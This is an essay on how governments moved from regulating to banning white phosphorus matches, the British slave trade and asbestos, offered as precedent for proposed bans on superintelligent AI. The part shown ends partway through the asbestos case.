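# How states move from regulating a dangerous technology to banning it, and whether they could ban dangerous AI

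## Regulation, prohibition and the steps between

A government can limit the harm from an activity by regulating or prohibiting it. Regulation keeps the activity lawful but subjects it to rules such as limits, licences, inspections or labels. Prohibition, or a ban, makes the activity unlawful, with or without listed exemptions. Historians and political scientists have studied how states moved from regulating to banning the slave trade, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and several kinds of weapon. The European Union already prohibits some AI practices, and as of 2026 campaigners and some legislators want to ban superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human ability in most domains (each bill and treaty draft defines it differently).

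Several arrangements lie between a rule and a permanent ban. A phase-out reaches a ban through scheduled cuts that end at or near zero. A moratorium, or pause, is a ban that lasts until a set date or until a stated condition is met. A pre-emptive ban comes before the technology is in use, when there is no industry to shut down. The line between regulation and a ban can be blurry, because a licence that no applicant can obtain works as a ban, as does a prohibitory tax, which is set so high that it ends the taxed activity.

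Lawmakers also have to decide whether to forbid a technology's use, sale, possession or development, or access to an input it needs. A ban on sale does not apply to private users. If development is banned, inspectors may struggle to tell forbidden laboratory work from permitted work. Restricting an input makes sense when the finished product would be hard to find or would be found too late. Much of the vocabulary of the AI proposals comes from this reasoning. A precursor is a capability or input that a law restricts because it could lead to superintelligence. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system above which a rule applies.

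### White phosphorus matches

Strike-anywhere matches once had white phosphorus in their heads. A tenth of a gram of white phosphorus can kill, and its fumes gave match workers a jaw disease commonly called phossy jaw. Ward (1926), in *Phosphorus Necrosis in the Manufacture of Fireworks*, collected the medical accounts for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Most doctors thought the fumes entered through decayed teeth, though two of them reported a case in a matchmaker with perfectly sound teeth. The gums swelled and the teeth loosened, and then, over months or years, the bone died and came away in pieces up to three inches long. Some patients died of sepsis.

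European governments tried rules first. Ward lists a 10 per cent cap on the phosphorus, ventilating machinery, prescribed room sizes, shorter hours, dental inspection, special clothing and mouthwash. In Britain the physician Thomas Oliver, reporting to the Home Office in 1899, wanted separate rooms for mixing, dipping, drying and boxing, a fan at each dipping table, and a mug for every worker to gargle from.

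Rules of this kind nearly worked. Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill* records a Commons debate on replacing them with a ban. Aretas Akers-Douglas, a former Home Secretary, told the House that ventilation, cleanliness, inspection and the separation of dangerous processes had reduced the disease to five cases in 1904 and none in 1906. The Earl of Ronaldshay added that nine of the ten factories still using white phosphorus had gone five years without a case, and asked why a ban was necessary.

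Herbert Gladstone, the Home Secretary, conceded that there were few cases, but replied that only continual watchfulness had kept the number down and that even one case of so dreadful a disease would justify the bill. He added that his officials had begun work on tighter rules and found they would cost the trade a good deal. Britain therefore prohibited the white phosphorus match when regulation had almost ended the disease, partly because a ban was simpler and looked less expensive than further regulation. Ward writes that in Europe as a whole the rules failed and governments turned to a ban as the only solution left, but this account fits the British debate badly.

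Germany, Denmark, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland had already signed a convention at Berne on 26 September 1906. The convention, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909), bound them to prohibit the manufacture, importation and sale of matches containing white phosphorus. Hansard (1906) records Gladstone confirming that the British government had instructed its delegates not to sign. The UK Parliament's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (1908) made it unlawful, from 1 January 1910, to use white phosphorus in making matches, or to import such matches, sell them or hold them for sale, though retailers had an extra year. Britain joined the convention a week after the Act became law.

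In the United States few people knew that the disease existed. Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) quotes the physician Alice Hamilton, who had heard from doctors that American match factories were too clean to cause it. In 1908 John Andrews, of the American Association for Labor Legislation, showed her a report with more than 150 cases. The association began a campaign for abolition the next year, and nearly everyone with an interest in the trade supported it. But no state wanted to act first and lose its factories to another state, and Congress had no clear power over what a manufacturer did inside a single state. Cushman (1920), in *Studies in the Police Power of the National Government*, suggested that the limits on Congress looked odd to ordinary people, because it could suppress the sale of adulterated food but could not prohibit child labour.

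Congress could, however, use taxes. In *McCray v. United States* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts may not inquire into the motive behind an excise tax that Congress has the power to levy. The tax in that case fell on artificially coloured margarine, at a rate that the encyclopedia entry *McCray v. United States* describes as prohibitive. The reformers used their tax before 1922, when the Court narrowed the ruling in a case about a tax on child labour.

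The U.S. Congress therefore passed *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), which set a tax of two cents per hundred matches, payable in stamps on each packet. The smallest shipping case that the Act allowed held 14,400 matches and so carried $2.88 in tax. The tax began on 1 July 1913 but did not apply to manufacturers' sales until 1915. Congress had much clearer authority at the national border, where it banned imports outright from 1 January 1913 and exports after 1 January 1914. The tax was no gentler than the British ban. A British shopkeeper who sold the matches could forfeit them, while an American manufacturer who defrauded the government of the tax could lose his factory and go to prison for up to three years.

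This would have been difficult while one or two firms owned the substitute, a product that does the same job without the harm. Chemists had known of a non-poisonous form of phosphorus since 1845, but a safe match that still struck anywhere depended on a different compound, phosphorus sesquisulphide. The Diamond Match Company held the American patent, so a tax on white phosphorus would have given Diamond the market. President Taft publicly asked the company to give up the patent, and according to Appalachian History it did so on 28 January 1911, some fourteen months before the Act. Rival firms could then comply and stay in business, which removed their best reason to oppose the tax.

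British ministers had faced the same objection. Gladstone told the Commons that he could not shut out imports and leave two or three manufacturers with an advantage over the rest. The patent owners therefore agreed to license the other makers at a nominal price, and Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to compel a licence in case they changed their minds. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits the American outcome to both the tax and the substitute, and there is no obvious way to separate their effects.

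Parliament and Congress both limited the ban to matches, so white phosphorus itself stayed legal. Ward wrote in 1926 because phossy jaw had come back, among workers who made fireworks or extracted phosphorus. Only three of the 57 American fireworks factories used white phosphorus, but that was enough to cause new cases.

### The legal instruments

A state that wants to end an activity has six main instruments, and it can combine them.

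- A criminal statute makes the activity an offence that prosecutors can bring before a court. It is the plainest form of ban, and it needs a majority in the legislature.
- An agency rule comes from a ministry or regulator, under powers that the legislature granted earlier. Officials can act without a new law, but a court can strike the rule down if they exceed those powers or justify it badly.
- A tax discourages an activity or, at a prohibitory rate, ends it. It suits a legislature whose power to ban is in doubt, and it turns the tax collector into an inspector.
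- A funding restriction withdraws public money. The activity stays lawful for anyone who can pay for it privately.
- A trade ban stops goods at the border. Under the American Act of 1912 every imported match, poisonous or not, needed a certificate of inspection from the government of the country that made it.
- A treaty binds states. The Berne Convention placed no duty on any match manufacturer: each government had to pass and enforce its own law, and to send the others its reports on how it applied that law.

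### Two accounts of how bans arise

Ethan Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, asked why some bans spread to almost every country. His cases included piracy, the slave trade, drug trafficking and the killing of endangered animals. He found that they shared a pattern of "four or five stages" (quoted in To Prove Nothing's reading notes, *Nadelman*, 2008). At first, most societies accept the activity under certain conditions, and states often take part in it. Then legal scholars, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" recast it as an evil, and open government involvement loses its legitimacy. Next, campaigners press all states to criminalize it and agree on international conventions. If they succeed, criminal law and police action against it spread through much of the world, coordinated by international institutions. Sometimes, in a fifth stage, the activity survives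 only on a small scale and in obscure places.

Nadelmann explains well why states build these regimes. No government can police a cross-border crime alone, and people also have moral and religious feelings that are independent of economic or political advantage. He also explains well why a ban with wide support may still fail. Much depends on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement (a pirate ship is easier to find than a packet of heroin). *Banning Evil* applied the same five stages to cluster munitions, where a ban has to stop soldiers and arms makers instead of smugglers.

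The scheme largely leaves out regulation, though. In it, an activity goes from being accepted to being seen as evil, whereas the white phosphorus match stayed legal for years although every government involved knew it was dangerous. The stages also leave out the price of the alternative and who owns the patent, both of which mattered a good deal in the match trade.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) looks more broadly at how norms of any kind develop. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and divides its life into three stages. In the first, emergence, "norm entrepreneurs" working from an organisation try to persuade a critical mass of states to adopt the norm. The second stage, the cascade, follows a tipping point. Other states then join quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they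 want legitimacy, conformity and esteem. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. Tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and it matters which states those are, because the norm's goal may be impossible to achieve without some of them.

Their best evidence is votes for women. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage in the eighty-odd years to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty. Adoption of the Berne Convention followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. According to the Dutch government's treaty database's *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*, twelve states had ratified or joined by the end of 1914. None joined for the next five years, then thirteen did between December 1919 and the end of 1925. The New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) attributed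 this to the International Labour Conference of 1919, which had recommended the convention to all its members. There are also signs of imitation, since the New Zealand Parliament's *Phosphorus Matches Act 1910* (1910) repeats the British definition of white phosphorus word for word. The pattern of adoption is limited evidence, though, because a world war explains much of the gap, and some of the later parties, including Poland and Czechoslovakia, had not existed as independent states in 1914.

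Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that scholars had shown that norms reach tipping points, but had not explained why and could not predict when or where. They pass on a suggestion that norms against bodily harm to vulnerable people spread well between countries, especially when the chain from cause to injury is short. A factory worker's rotting jaw fits that description. But they also report an objection from Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons and argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states have not banned. If he is right, the nature of the harm does not determine what states ban.

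Finnemore and Sikkink stress that many norms never reach the tipping point, but their three stages run in one direction, and they do not describe how states abandon a norm that has already spread. They also separate the strength of a norm from actual behaviour, which is sensible as method but means that a full cascade of signatures can coexist with a good deal of cheating. Both accounts start from things that people already do, so they help less with pre-emptive bans. Research on technologies that nobody ever built approaches that problem through cases where there was no existing practice to ban.

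### Questions for comparing bans

Five questions get at what these accounts leave out, and they apply to any ban, whatever the technology.

American doctors had denied that phossy jaw existed in their country, and it took an investigator from outside the match industry to count the cases and show the harm.

It also matters who lost by the ban, and how much. In Britain the losers were few and their losses modest. Hansard (1908) records a request to exempt matches that importers had already contracted to buy, but the Act contains no such exemption. Ronaldshay read out a telegram from a Peterborough grocer who had three years' stock, and members responded with cries of disbelief. The House refused to give retailers more time.

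The next questions are what replaced the activity and whether everyone whose livelihood depended on the old product could get the new one.

Verification is inspection or measurement that shows whether those bound by a ban are obeying it. It was easy with matches because officials did not have to judge anyone's intentions. A British factory inspector could take samples of any material in use at any time, and the occupier could keep half of each sample for his own test. American revenue officers could look for the stamp.

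The last question is whether the ban held. Any party to the Berne Convention could leave after its first five years by giving a year's notice, but the Dutch government's treaty database shows no renunciations. Montenegro took on the obligation as recently as 2007.

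## The British slave trade: limits in 1788, abolition in 1807

Parliament limited the slave trade in 1788 and abolished it nineteen years later, a century before the match bill. The trade is one of the cases behind Nadelmann's stages, and Britain had more to lose from a ban than any other country. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain carried 52 per cent of the people shipped as slaves between 1791 and 1805. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar at the end of that period, and both shares were rising.

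### Dolben's Act and the *Brookes*

Parliament first limited crowding on slave ships. The Act that Sir William Dolben proposed in 1788, printed in Teaching Legal History's *Regulated Slave Trade Act (1788)*, let a British ship carry five enslaved people for every three tons of its capacity up to 201 tons, and one more for each ton above that. A captain forfeited £30 for every person over the limit, and £100 if he obstructed an official who came to count. Customs also paid the captain £100 and the surgeon £50 if no more than two captives in a hundred died between the ship's arrival off Africa and its arrival in the West Indies, and half as much if three in a hundred died.

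The Act limited the Liverpool ship *Brookes* to 454 people. The ship was "a vessel of 320 tons", according to Bridgeman Images' *Description of a Slave Ship, 1789 (print)*, so its first 201 tons allowed 335 people (201 × 5/3) and the remaining 119 tons allowed 119 more. A separate limit allowed a ship of its size 272 males taller than four feet four inches. Before the Act, the *Brookes* had carried as many as 609 people at one time, according to a caption transcribed in the National Archives' *Stowage of the British Slave Ship Brookes, 1790*. The new limit was about a quarter lower than that.

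The Act may also have changed who was on board. World History Commons' *The Dolben's Act of 1788* argues that it brought more children into the trade, and describes it as capping them at two fifths of the captives. The Act's text sets no such cap, but it counts every five children above that share as four people. Together with the tighter limit on tall males, this discount would have given captains a reason to buy children.

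The Act was due to expire after a year, but Parliament continued the policy. The Act of 1797, reproduced in *Regulating the shipping of slaves in British vessels*, has the same ratio.

Abolitionists turned the legal limit into their best-known piece of evidence. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan and Sections of a Slave Ship* recounts that Captain Parrey, a naval officer, had measured nine slave ships for an official enquiry. William Elford and the Plymouth abolition society used the *Brookes* for a plan of captives packed into a hull, which they published in late 1788, after the Act came into force. The London abolition committee improved the drawing and sent it to MPs in April 1789. Understanding Slavery's *Description of a slave ship, c.1788* gives a print run of more than 7,000.

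The version in the National Archives says the drawing allots each man a space six feet by one foot four inches, each woman slightly less length, and each boy five feet by one foot two inches. It adds that captives seldom had so much room, even after the Act. Understanding Slavery counts 482 people on the print, 28 more than the law allowed, and Social History for Every Classroom describes the load as illegal. But the caption gives the legal figure of 454, and Royal Museums Greenwich's *Plan of the BROOKES slave ship* says the plan shows how people could be legally stowed. Because the ship in the picture roughly obeyed the law, the print made a case against the trade itself rather than for more inspectors.

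### The campaign and the vote of 1792

The London committee had formed in 1787. Most of its money and organisation came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, but Kaufmann and Pape explain that they put forward conservative Anglicans, who looked less threatening to Parliament. One was Thomas Clarkson, who toured the slave ports, interviewed crews and collected shackles and branding irons. According to UK Parliament's *Key dates*, other testimony came from the former slave Olaudah Equiano, who published his autobiography in 1789, and from James Towne, a carpenter on slave ships, who gave evidence to a Commons committee in 1791.

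People who had no vote could still boycott slave-grown sugar and sign petitions. UK Parliament's *1807 abolition of the slave trade* notes that supporters boycotted slave-produced goods. They also signed petitions in numbers that Parliament had not seen before. Kaufmann and Pape count 102 petitions in 1788, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 there were 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to nearly a fifth of the adult male population. Contemporaries noticed that more people had signed than had elected the House of Commons.

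In 1791 the Commons rejected an abolition bill by 163 votes to 88, according to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*. It debated abolition again on 2 April 1792, beginning with the petitions. The Diary's *Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* reports "a great number" of them. This time the Commons voted to abolish the trade gradually, and it later settled on 1796 as the end date.

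That vote had no legal force without the House of Lords, which never passed the measure. The Lords chose to hear evidence themselves, and the Bishop of London later recalled sitting through a whole year of it. Setting abolition for 1796 was also risky, because the majority for it had to last until then. By that time Britain was at war with revolutionary France. Kaufmann and Pape describe how the execution of Louis XVI frightened conservatives into opposing every kind of reform, and how France's abolition of slavery made the British campaign look revolutionary too.

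Parliament had meanwhile asked the King to instruct colonial governors to secure better treatment for slaves. In 1807 Lord Grenville, by then prime minister, described the results to the Lords in a speech reprinted as Grenville's *Slave Trade Abolition Bill* (2021). After three slaves were murdered in Barbados, the governor discovered that the penalty for killing a slave was a fine of eleven pounds. He proposed the death penalty, and the island's assembly responded with insults. Grenville had heard that the assembly later gave way, but a slave still could not testify against a white man. He concluded that Parliament had the order wrong and should abolish the trade first, then expect better regulation in the colonies.

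Grenville had earlier opposed a partial measure. Masonic Periodicals' *Parliamentary Proceedings* reports that in 1794 he moved to postpone a bill on the slave-carrying trade because he wanted total abolition, and the Lords agreed by 45 votes to 4. The Commons voted down further bills through the later 1790s. Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning* records that the Commons passed one in 1804 by 69 votes to 36, but that bill failed in the Lords, and the Commons defeated the next one in 1805.

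### A war measure in 1806

The Act of 23 May 1806, reproduced in pdavis.nl's *An Act to prevent the Importation of Slaves*, broke the deadlock without mentioning abolition. It strengthened a royal order of August 1805 that restricted the supply of slaves to enemy colonies Britain had captured. It also barred British subjects from taking slaves to any foreign colony, and foreign slave ships from fitting out in British ports. Lord Darnley defended it as mere wartime policy, since Britain might have to hand the captured islands back when peace came.

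The Duke of Clarence, who opposed the bill, told the Lords that it would end nearly two-thirds of the trade, since more than 22,000 of some 38,000 slaves went on from the British islands to foreign colonies. His figures come to about 58 per cent, and he had a motive to exaggerate the loss. Discovering Bristol gives a higher estimate of between two-thirds and three-quarters.

Sources disagree about whether the bill fooled anyone. UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* calls it a clever strategy that opponents saw through only at the third reading. Kaufmann and Pape call it a thin pretence that fooled no one. Hansard's *HL Deb 16 May 1806 vol 7 cc227-36* records peers calling it abolition in disguise during the final Lords debate, and the Bishop of St Asaph replying that he would destroy the trade by any means, "whether fair or foul". But a fortnight earlier, Sir Robert Peel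 had apologised to the Commons for missing the previous stages, explaining that he had not realised how much harm the bill would do, so at least one opponent had overlooked its effects at first. The Commons passed the bill by only 35 votes to 13, and the Lords by 43 to 18.

The bill also divided the people who profited from slavery. Merchants who sold slaves to foreign colonies would lose that business, but planters in the older British islands would face weaker competitors. Lord Holland said every planter he had spoken to was in favour. Sir William Young told the Commons that estate owners were earning less than two-thirds of what they had twenty years before, and called the bill a boon to them.

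Regulation had become an argument against a ban. In Hansard's *HC Deb 01 May 1806 vol 6 cc1021-5*, an MP named Rose objected that the Americans already carried on the trade without Britain's humane rules, and Peel warned that if Britain gave up the trade, others would take it up without those rules. Charles James Fox, the foreign secretary, said that the people who had opposed limits on the trade, warning that they would soon leave no trade to abolish, later cited those limits as a reason abolition was unnecessary. He expected them to use the new Act in the same way.

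Fox and his colleagues therefore moved quickly. On 10 June he proposed that the Commons commit itself to total abolition (African Business, *Slavery British MPs in their own words*, 2011). In July Parliament barred new ships from entering the trade after 1 August (pdavis.nl, *Legislation on the slave trade*). This kept merchants from investing in a last rush, so fewer owners would lose money on new ships if the trade was abolished.

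### Abolition in 1807

Fox died that year, but the November election strengthened his party. Grenville introduced the abolition bill himself, whereas earlier prime ministers had left such bills to individual members. The Lords gave it a second reading by 100 votes to 34. Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1807 vol 8 cc945-95* records that the Commons followed on that date by 283 to 16.

Much of the argument was about whether the colonies could manage without new captives. Grenville argued that they could, citing population figures for Jamaica. Deaths among the enslaved had exceeded births by 3.5 per cent between 1698 and 1730, but by about 1800 the excess had fallen to about 0.04 per cent, which he attributed to new arrivals. Planters could therefore replace people shipped from Africa with people born into slavery, which made the ban affordable for them but left slavery itself in place.

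Opponents also said that other countries would take over whatever trade Britain gave up, an objection also raised against proposals to ban AI superintelligence. One merchant with Jamaican connections told the Commons that trading houses in Paris and Madrid had asked a friend of his, a leading British merchant, to supply 15,000 Africans to Cuba. The friend declined because his firm did not deal in slaves, but he sent them information from Liverpool and London. It convinced them that they could find cheaper suppliers elsewhere, since British regulations made the voyage too expensive. If the story is true, Dolben's limits had raised British slave traders' costs and were already sending business to other countries.

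Grenville gave a moral and a practical reply to the argument that other countries would take over the trade if Britain gave it up. He said that a man may not rob a traveller just because bandits would otherwise do it. He also argued that other countries could not easily replace Britain, because the United States was about to ban imports, the British navy was blocking the French and Spanish islands, and Portugal lacked both customers and capital. This practical argument held only while the war lasted.

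The Act applied from 1 May 1807, but ships that had already left Britain could land captives in the West Indies until 1 March 1808. The Act contained no compensation fund, although opponents had asked for one and pointed out that Parliament had recently compensated people who lost business to the new London docks.

### Enforcement at home and at sea

The Act of 1807 relied on fines, which a successful slave trader could treat as a business expense. Parliament made the trade a felony in 1811, punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in 1824 made it piracy, a capital crime. HistoryNet claims that the 1811 law stopped British smugglers at once. Kaufmann and Pape are more doubtful, because after the war British subjects still traded under foreign flags and slave ships were still fitted out in British ports. The colonies also began to register their slaves after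 1812, which made smuggling easier to detect because officials could look for people who were not on the register.

Foreign ships were a much harder problem. Between 1808 and 1826, the United States, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the trade, but Britain could do little to enforce these promises without three further concessions. It wanted its warships to be able to search ships under the other country's flag, and it wanted mixed courts, with judges from both countries, to try the ships it seized. It also wanted those courts to condemn any ship fitted out for slaving, even one with no captives on board, since a captain caught before loading could otherwise escape. Other governments saw the searches as an attack on their sovereignty. Whenever one of them gave way, slavers switched to the flag of a country whose ships the navy had no right to search, often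 the United States.

Britain responded by sending more ships and using more force. Kaufmann and Pape count fewer than ten vessels on the West African patrol before 1835 and about thirty from 1844. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and of Brazilian ships in 1845, without either country's consent. In 1850 the navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban on the trade that September. The United States did not accept mutual searches until 1862, and Cuba banned slave imports in 1867.

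The patrols intercepted only a small part of the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. At its peak the campaign used more than 14 per cent of the fleet. But slavers still shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic from 1811 to 1850. The trade fell most when Brazil, the biggest remaining buyer, closed its market. Kaufmann and Pape nonetheless credit Britain with ending about 80 per cent of the trade, because they count its pressure on Brazil and Cuba as well as the captures.

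For part of this time, British demand for slave-grown sugar undermined the navy's efforts to suppress the slave trade. In 1846 Parliament repealed the duties that had favoured sugar from British colonies. Demand for Brazilian and Cuban sugar rose, and by the late 1840s traders were shipping more than 78,000 enslaved people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. They break down the cost as follows.

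| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic costs | 0.05 |
| Payment to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade and its supplies | 0.55 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24 |

The rows add up to 1.95, although the printed total is 1.78. By either figure, public spending on patrols and diplomacy was a tiny part of the cost. Most of the cost is business that Britain lost by abolishing the slave trade and then slavery, so the estimate depends on a guess about how the colonies would otherwise have grown. It is also an average, and the cost was much higher in some years than in others.

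Governments kept paying partly because Dissenters had become too important to offend. After 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate, and the gap between the two main parties never exceeded 16 per cent of the vote.

### Slavery and the payment to owners

The 1807 ban did not free anyone already enslaved in a British colony. Abolitionists had expected slavery to gradually die out once planters could not replace the people they worked to death. By 1823 abolitionists had seen little improvement in how planters treated enslaved people, and they began a second campaign, for emancipation. In 1833 abolitionists brought Parliament 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of British voters.

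The Act of that year was to free more than 800,000 people, but it first obliged them to work for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. Another round of petitions ended this arrangement in 1838. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation, all of it to the owners. Marginal Revolution puts this sum at about 5 per cent of GDP at the time, and HistoryNet at 40 per cent of the government's yearly income.

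Marginal Revolution defends the 1833 payment to slave owners as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Most abolitionists opposed it because they denied that one person could own another. According to Kaufmann and Pape, it passed because Parliament was still full of property owners who feared the precedent of taking property without compensation. The payment could still have been a practical necessity, since the bill needed those members' votes. The slave traders had received nothing in 1807, but they lost only future business, while the Act of 1833 took away what the law had treated as property.

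### Was the trade already in decline?

Historians have long debated whether the slave trade was still economically valuable to Britain when Parliament abolished it. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was in economic decline and that ending it suited British capitalism. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave economy was growing when Parliament turned against it.

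The output figures support Drescher. World sugar production reached a record 310,000 tons in 1805, and the West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07. In the thirty-five years after abolition, British West Indian sugar production fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape describe Williams's thesis as discredited and find almost no group in Britain that gained from the policy.

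The debates of 1806 and 1807 offer some support for Williams's case. Young described a glut and falling incomes, and Grenville said that planters had produce they could not sell. Young was defending the Act of 1806 and Grenville was arguing for abolition, so both had reason to stress the planters' troubles, but their claims fit the record output, because too much sugar lowers the price. Established planters facing a glut had little reason to defend the supply of slaves to their competitors, which helps explain how the Act of 1806 passed.

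It explains much less about the petitioners, who had to pay more for their sugar. Kaufmann and Pape trace the petitioners' commitment to their religion, especially their fear that God would punish England for a national sin. They also stress party politics: conservatives could concede abolition more easily than votes for the middle class or equal rights for Catholics. Gwee and Tan studied Parliament's later votes on whether to withdraw the naval patrols, and found that ideology explained support for the patrols better than any other factor. But those votes came decades after 1807. Britain had already given up its own slave trade, and members were deciding whether to keep paying to suppress other countries' trade.

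## Asbestos: a ban struck down in court and attempted again

The United States tried to ban asbestos in 1989 through an agency rule, whereas Parliament had ended the British slave trade by passing a law. The agency lost in court and tried again in 2024.

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that manufacturers put in insulation, cement, roofing and brake linings. Breathing the dust can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen). The cancers usually appear decades after exposure, so current cases are poor evidence of current working conditions. The main commercial kinds are blue, brown and white asbestos, and white (chrysotile) is by far the most widely used.

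### From dust rules to a ban in Britain

In 1928 a doctor named Seiler described scarred lungs in an asbestos worker who had no tuberculosis or other illness that could confuse the diagnosis. The British factory inspectorate then had a doctor and an engineer survey the industry. Their *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs* (Merewether and Price, 1930) described the disease and ways to suppress the dust. According to Ozonoff, they found signs of serious lung disease in one in four of the 363 asbestos textile mill workers they examined, and in 80 per cent of those with more than twenty years in the trade.

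The government responded in 1931 with rules that required exhaust ventilation on dusty processes, which inspectors had already been asking for. *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 rules, cites an official named Bridge, who claimed in 1928 that the inspectors' earlier pressure must have reduced the disease by lowering dust levels. The rules applied mainly to factories that processed asbestos, so they did not cover most of the people who fitted it as insulation in ships or cut it on building sites.

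Britain banned blue and brown asbestos by regulations made in 1985, after its manufacturers had largely stopped importing either kind. White asbestos stayed lawful for most purposes until November 1999. A European Union directive of July that year required every member state to ban it by the start of 2005, although states could exempt the asbestos diaphragms in existing chlorine plants. Britain's ban came five years before that deadline, but 69 years after the survey. Asbestos had many uses that each needed its own replacement, whereas the white phosphorus match was one product with one good substitute.

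### The American ban of 1989

American regulators also spent years tightening limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) allowed 12 fibres per cubic centimetre of workplace air in 1971 and had cut the limit to 0.2 by 1991. Meanwhile, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began working on a ban in 1979 under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure.

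In July 1989 the EPA issued a rule that prohibited the manufacture, import, processing and sale of almost all asbestos products, in stages that began in 1990, 1993 and 1996. A company could ask for more time if no substitute appeared. The EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if it discounted lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Manufacturers challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In October 1991 the court struck down the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, in an opinion by Judge Jerry Smith (Smith 1991).

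### The "least burdensome" test

The Act let the EPA regulate a chemical that presented an unreasonable risk, but only as far as necessary and "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the available requirements, starting with a ban, followed by bans on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping, and rules on commercial use and disposal. Smith read the list as ordered from most to least burdensome. Under that reading, an agency that wanted a ban had to start with the least burdensome option, work out the costs and benefits of each one, and show that nothing short of a ban would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

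The EPA had compared a complete end to asbestos manufacture only with no further regulation under the Act. The five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates. It had also declined to compare the ban with workplaces using the best dust controls then available, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was. The court said that some intermediate level of regulation might be better than either extreme, and that the agency had not shown otherwise.

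The EPA skipped the intermediate steps because it believed that no exposure was free of risk and that no other agency could deal with asbestos at every stage from mining to disposal. OSHA, for instance, could protect employees at work but not a car owner replacing his own brakes. Smith accepted that the EPA was right to use a law that covered every stage, but replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk and that some remaining risk might be acceptable in exchange for a cheaper rule.

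### The price of a life

The court also objected to the ban's cost per life saved. The agency's estimates, as Smith reports them, covered the thirteen years to 2000. The final row divides the agency's estimate of the total cost by its discounted estimate of 148 lives saved.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | About 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
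| Roof shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| The whole rule | 148 | 450–800 | 3–5 |

Smith noted that over the same period swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. But those products accounted for few of the lives the whole rule was expected to save. Nearly three-quarters of them would be saved by banning asbestos in brakes and similar products, where the court called the EPA's work its most impressive and the cost comparatively low. The average cost per life saved under the whole rule was therefore far below the figures Smith stressed.

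Some of the EPA's estimates of the ban's benefits were also doubtful. Where the EPA had no measurements of exposure, it used measurements from similar activities. It announced this only after the public hearings had closed, so manufacturers never had a chance to question the figures. Without the substituted data, the estimate for gaskets fell from 32 lives saved to fewer than seven, which would raise the cost to more than $30 million per life.

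### Was the court right?

The wording of the Act supports much of the court's decision. The senator who sponsored the phrase "least burdensome" had said that the agency should not impose one control if a less burdensome one would work, and the EPA accepted in its own brief that a ban was for risks it could not deal with in another way. The court's view that the Act listed controls in order from most to least burdensome is harder to defend. The last item on the list allowed the EPA to make a company replace or buy back its products, which could easily cost more than the warning labels several places above it. The Act also did not explicitly require the agency to estimate the cost of every control for every product.

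Smith's use of the thirteen-year period was inconsistent. He held that it was unreasonably short, since a worker who started at twenty would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation ended. He then used the same thirteen-year figures to show that the ban cost too much. A longer period would have increased the number of lives saved. But he also wanted the EPA to discount each death from the date of illness rather than exposure, which would have reduced the value assigned to each life saved, and nobody calculated the combined effect of the two changes.

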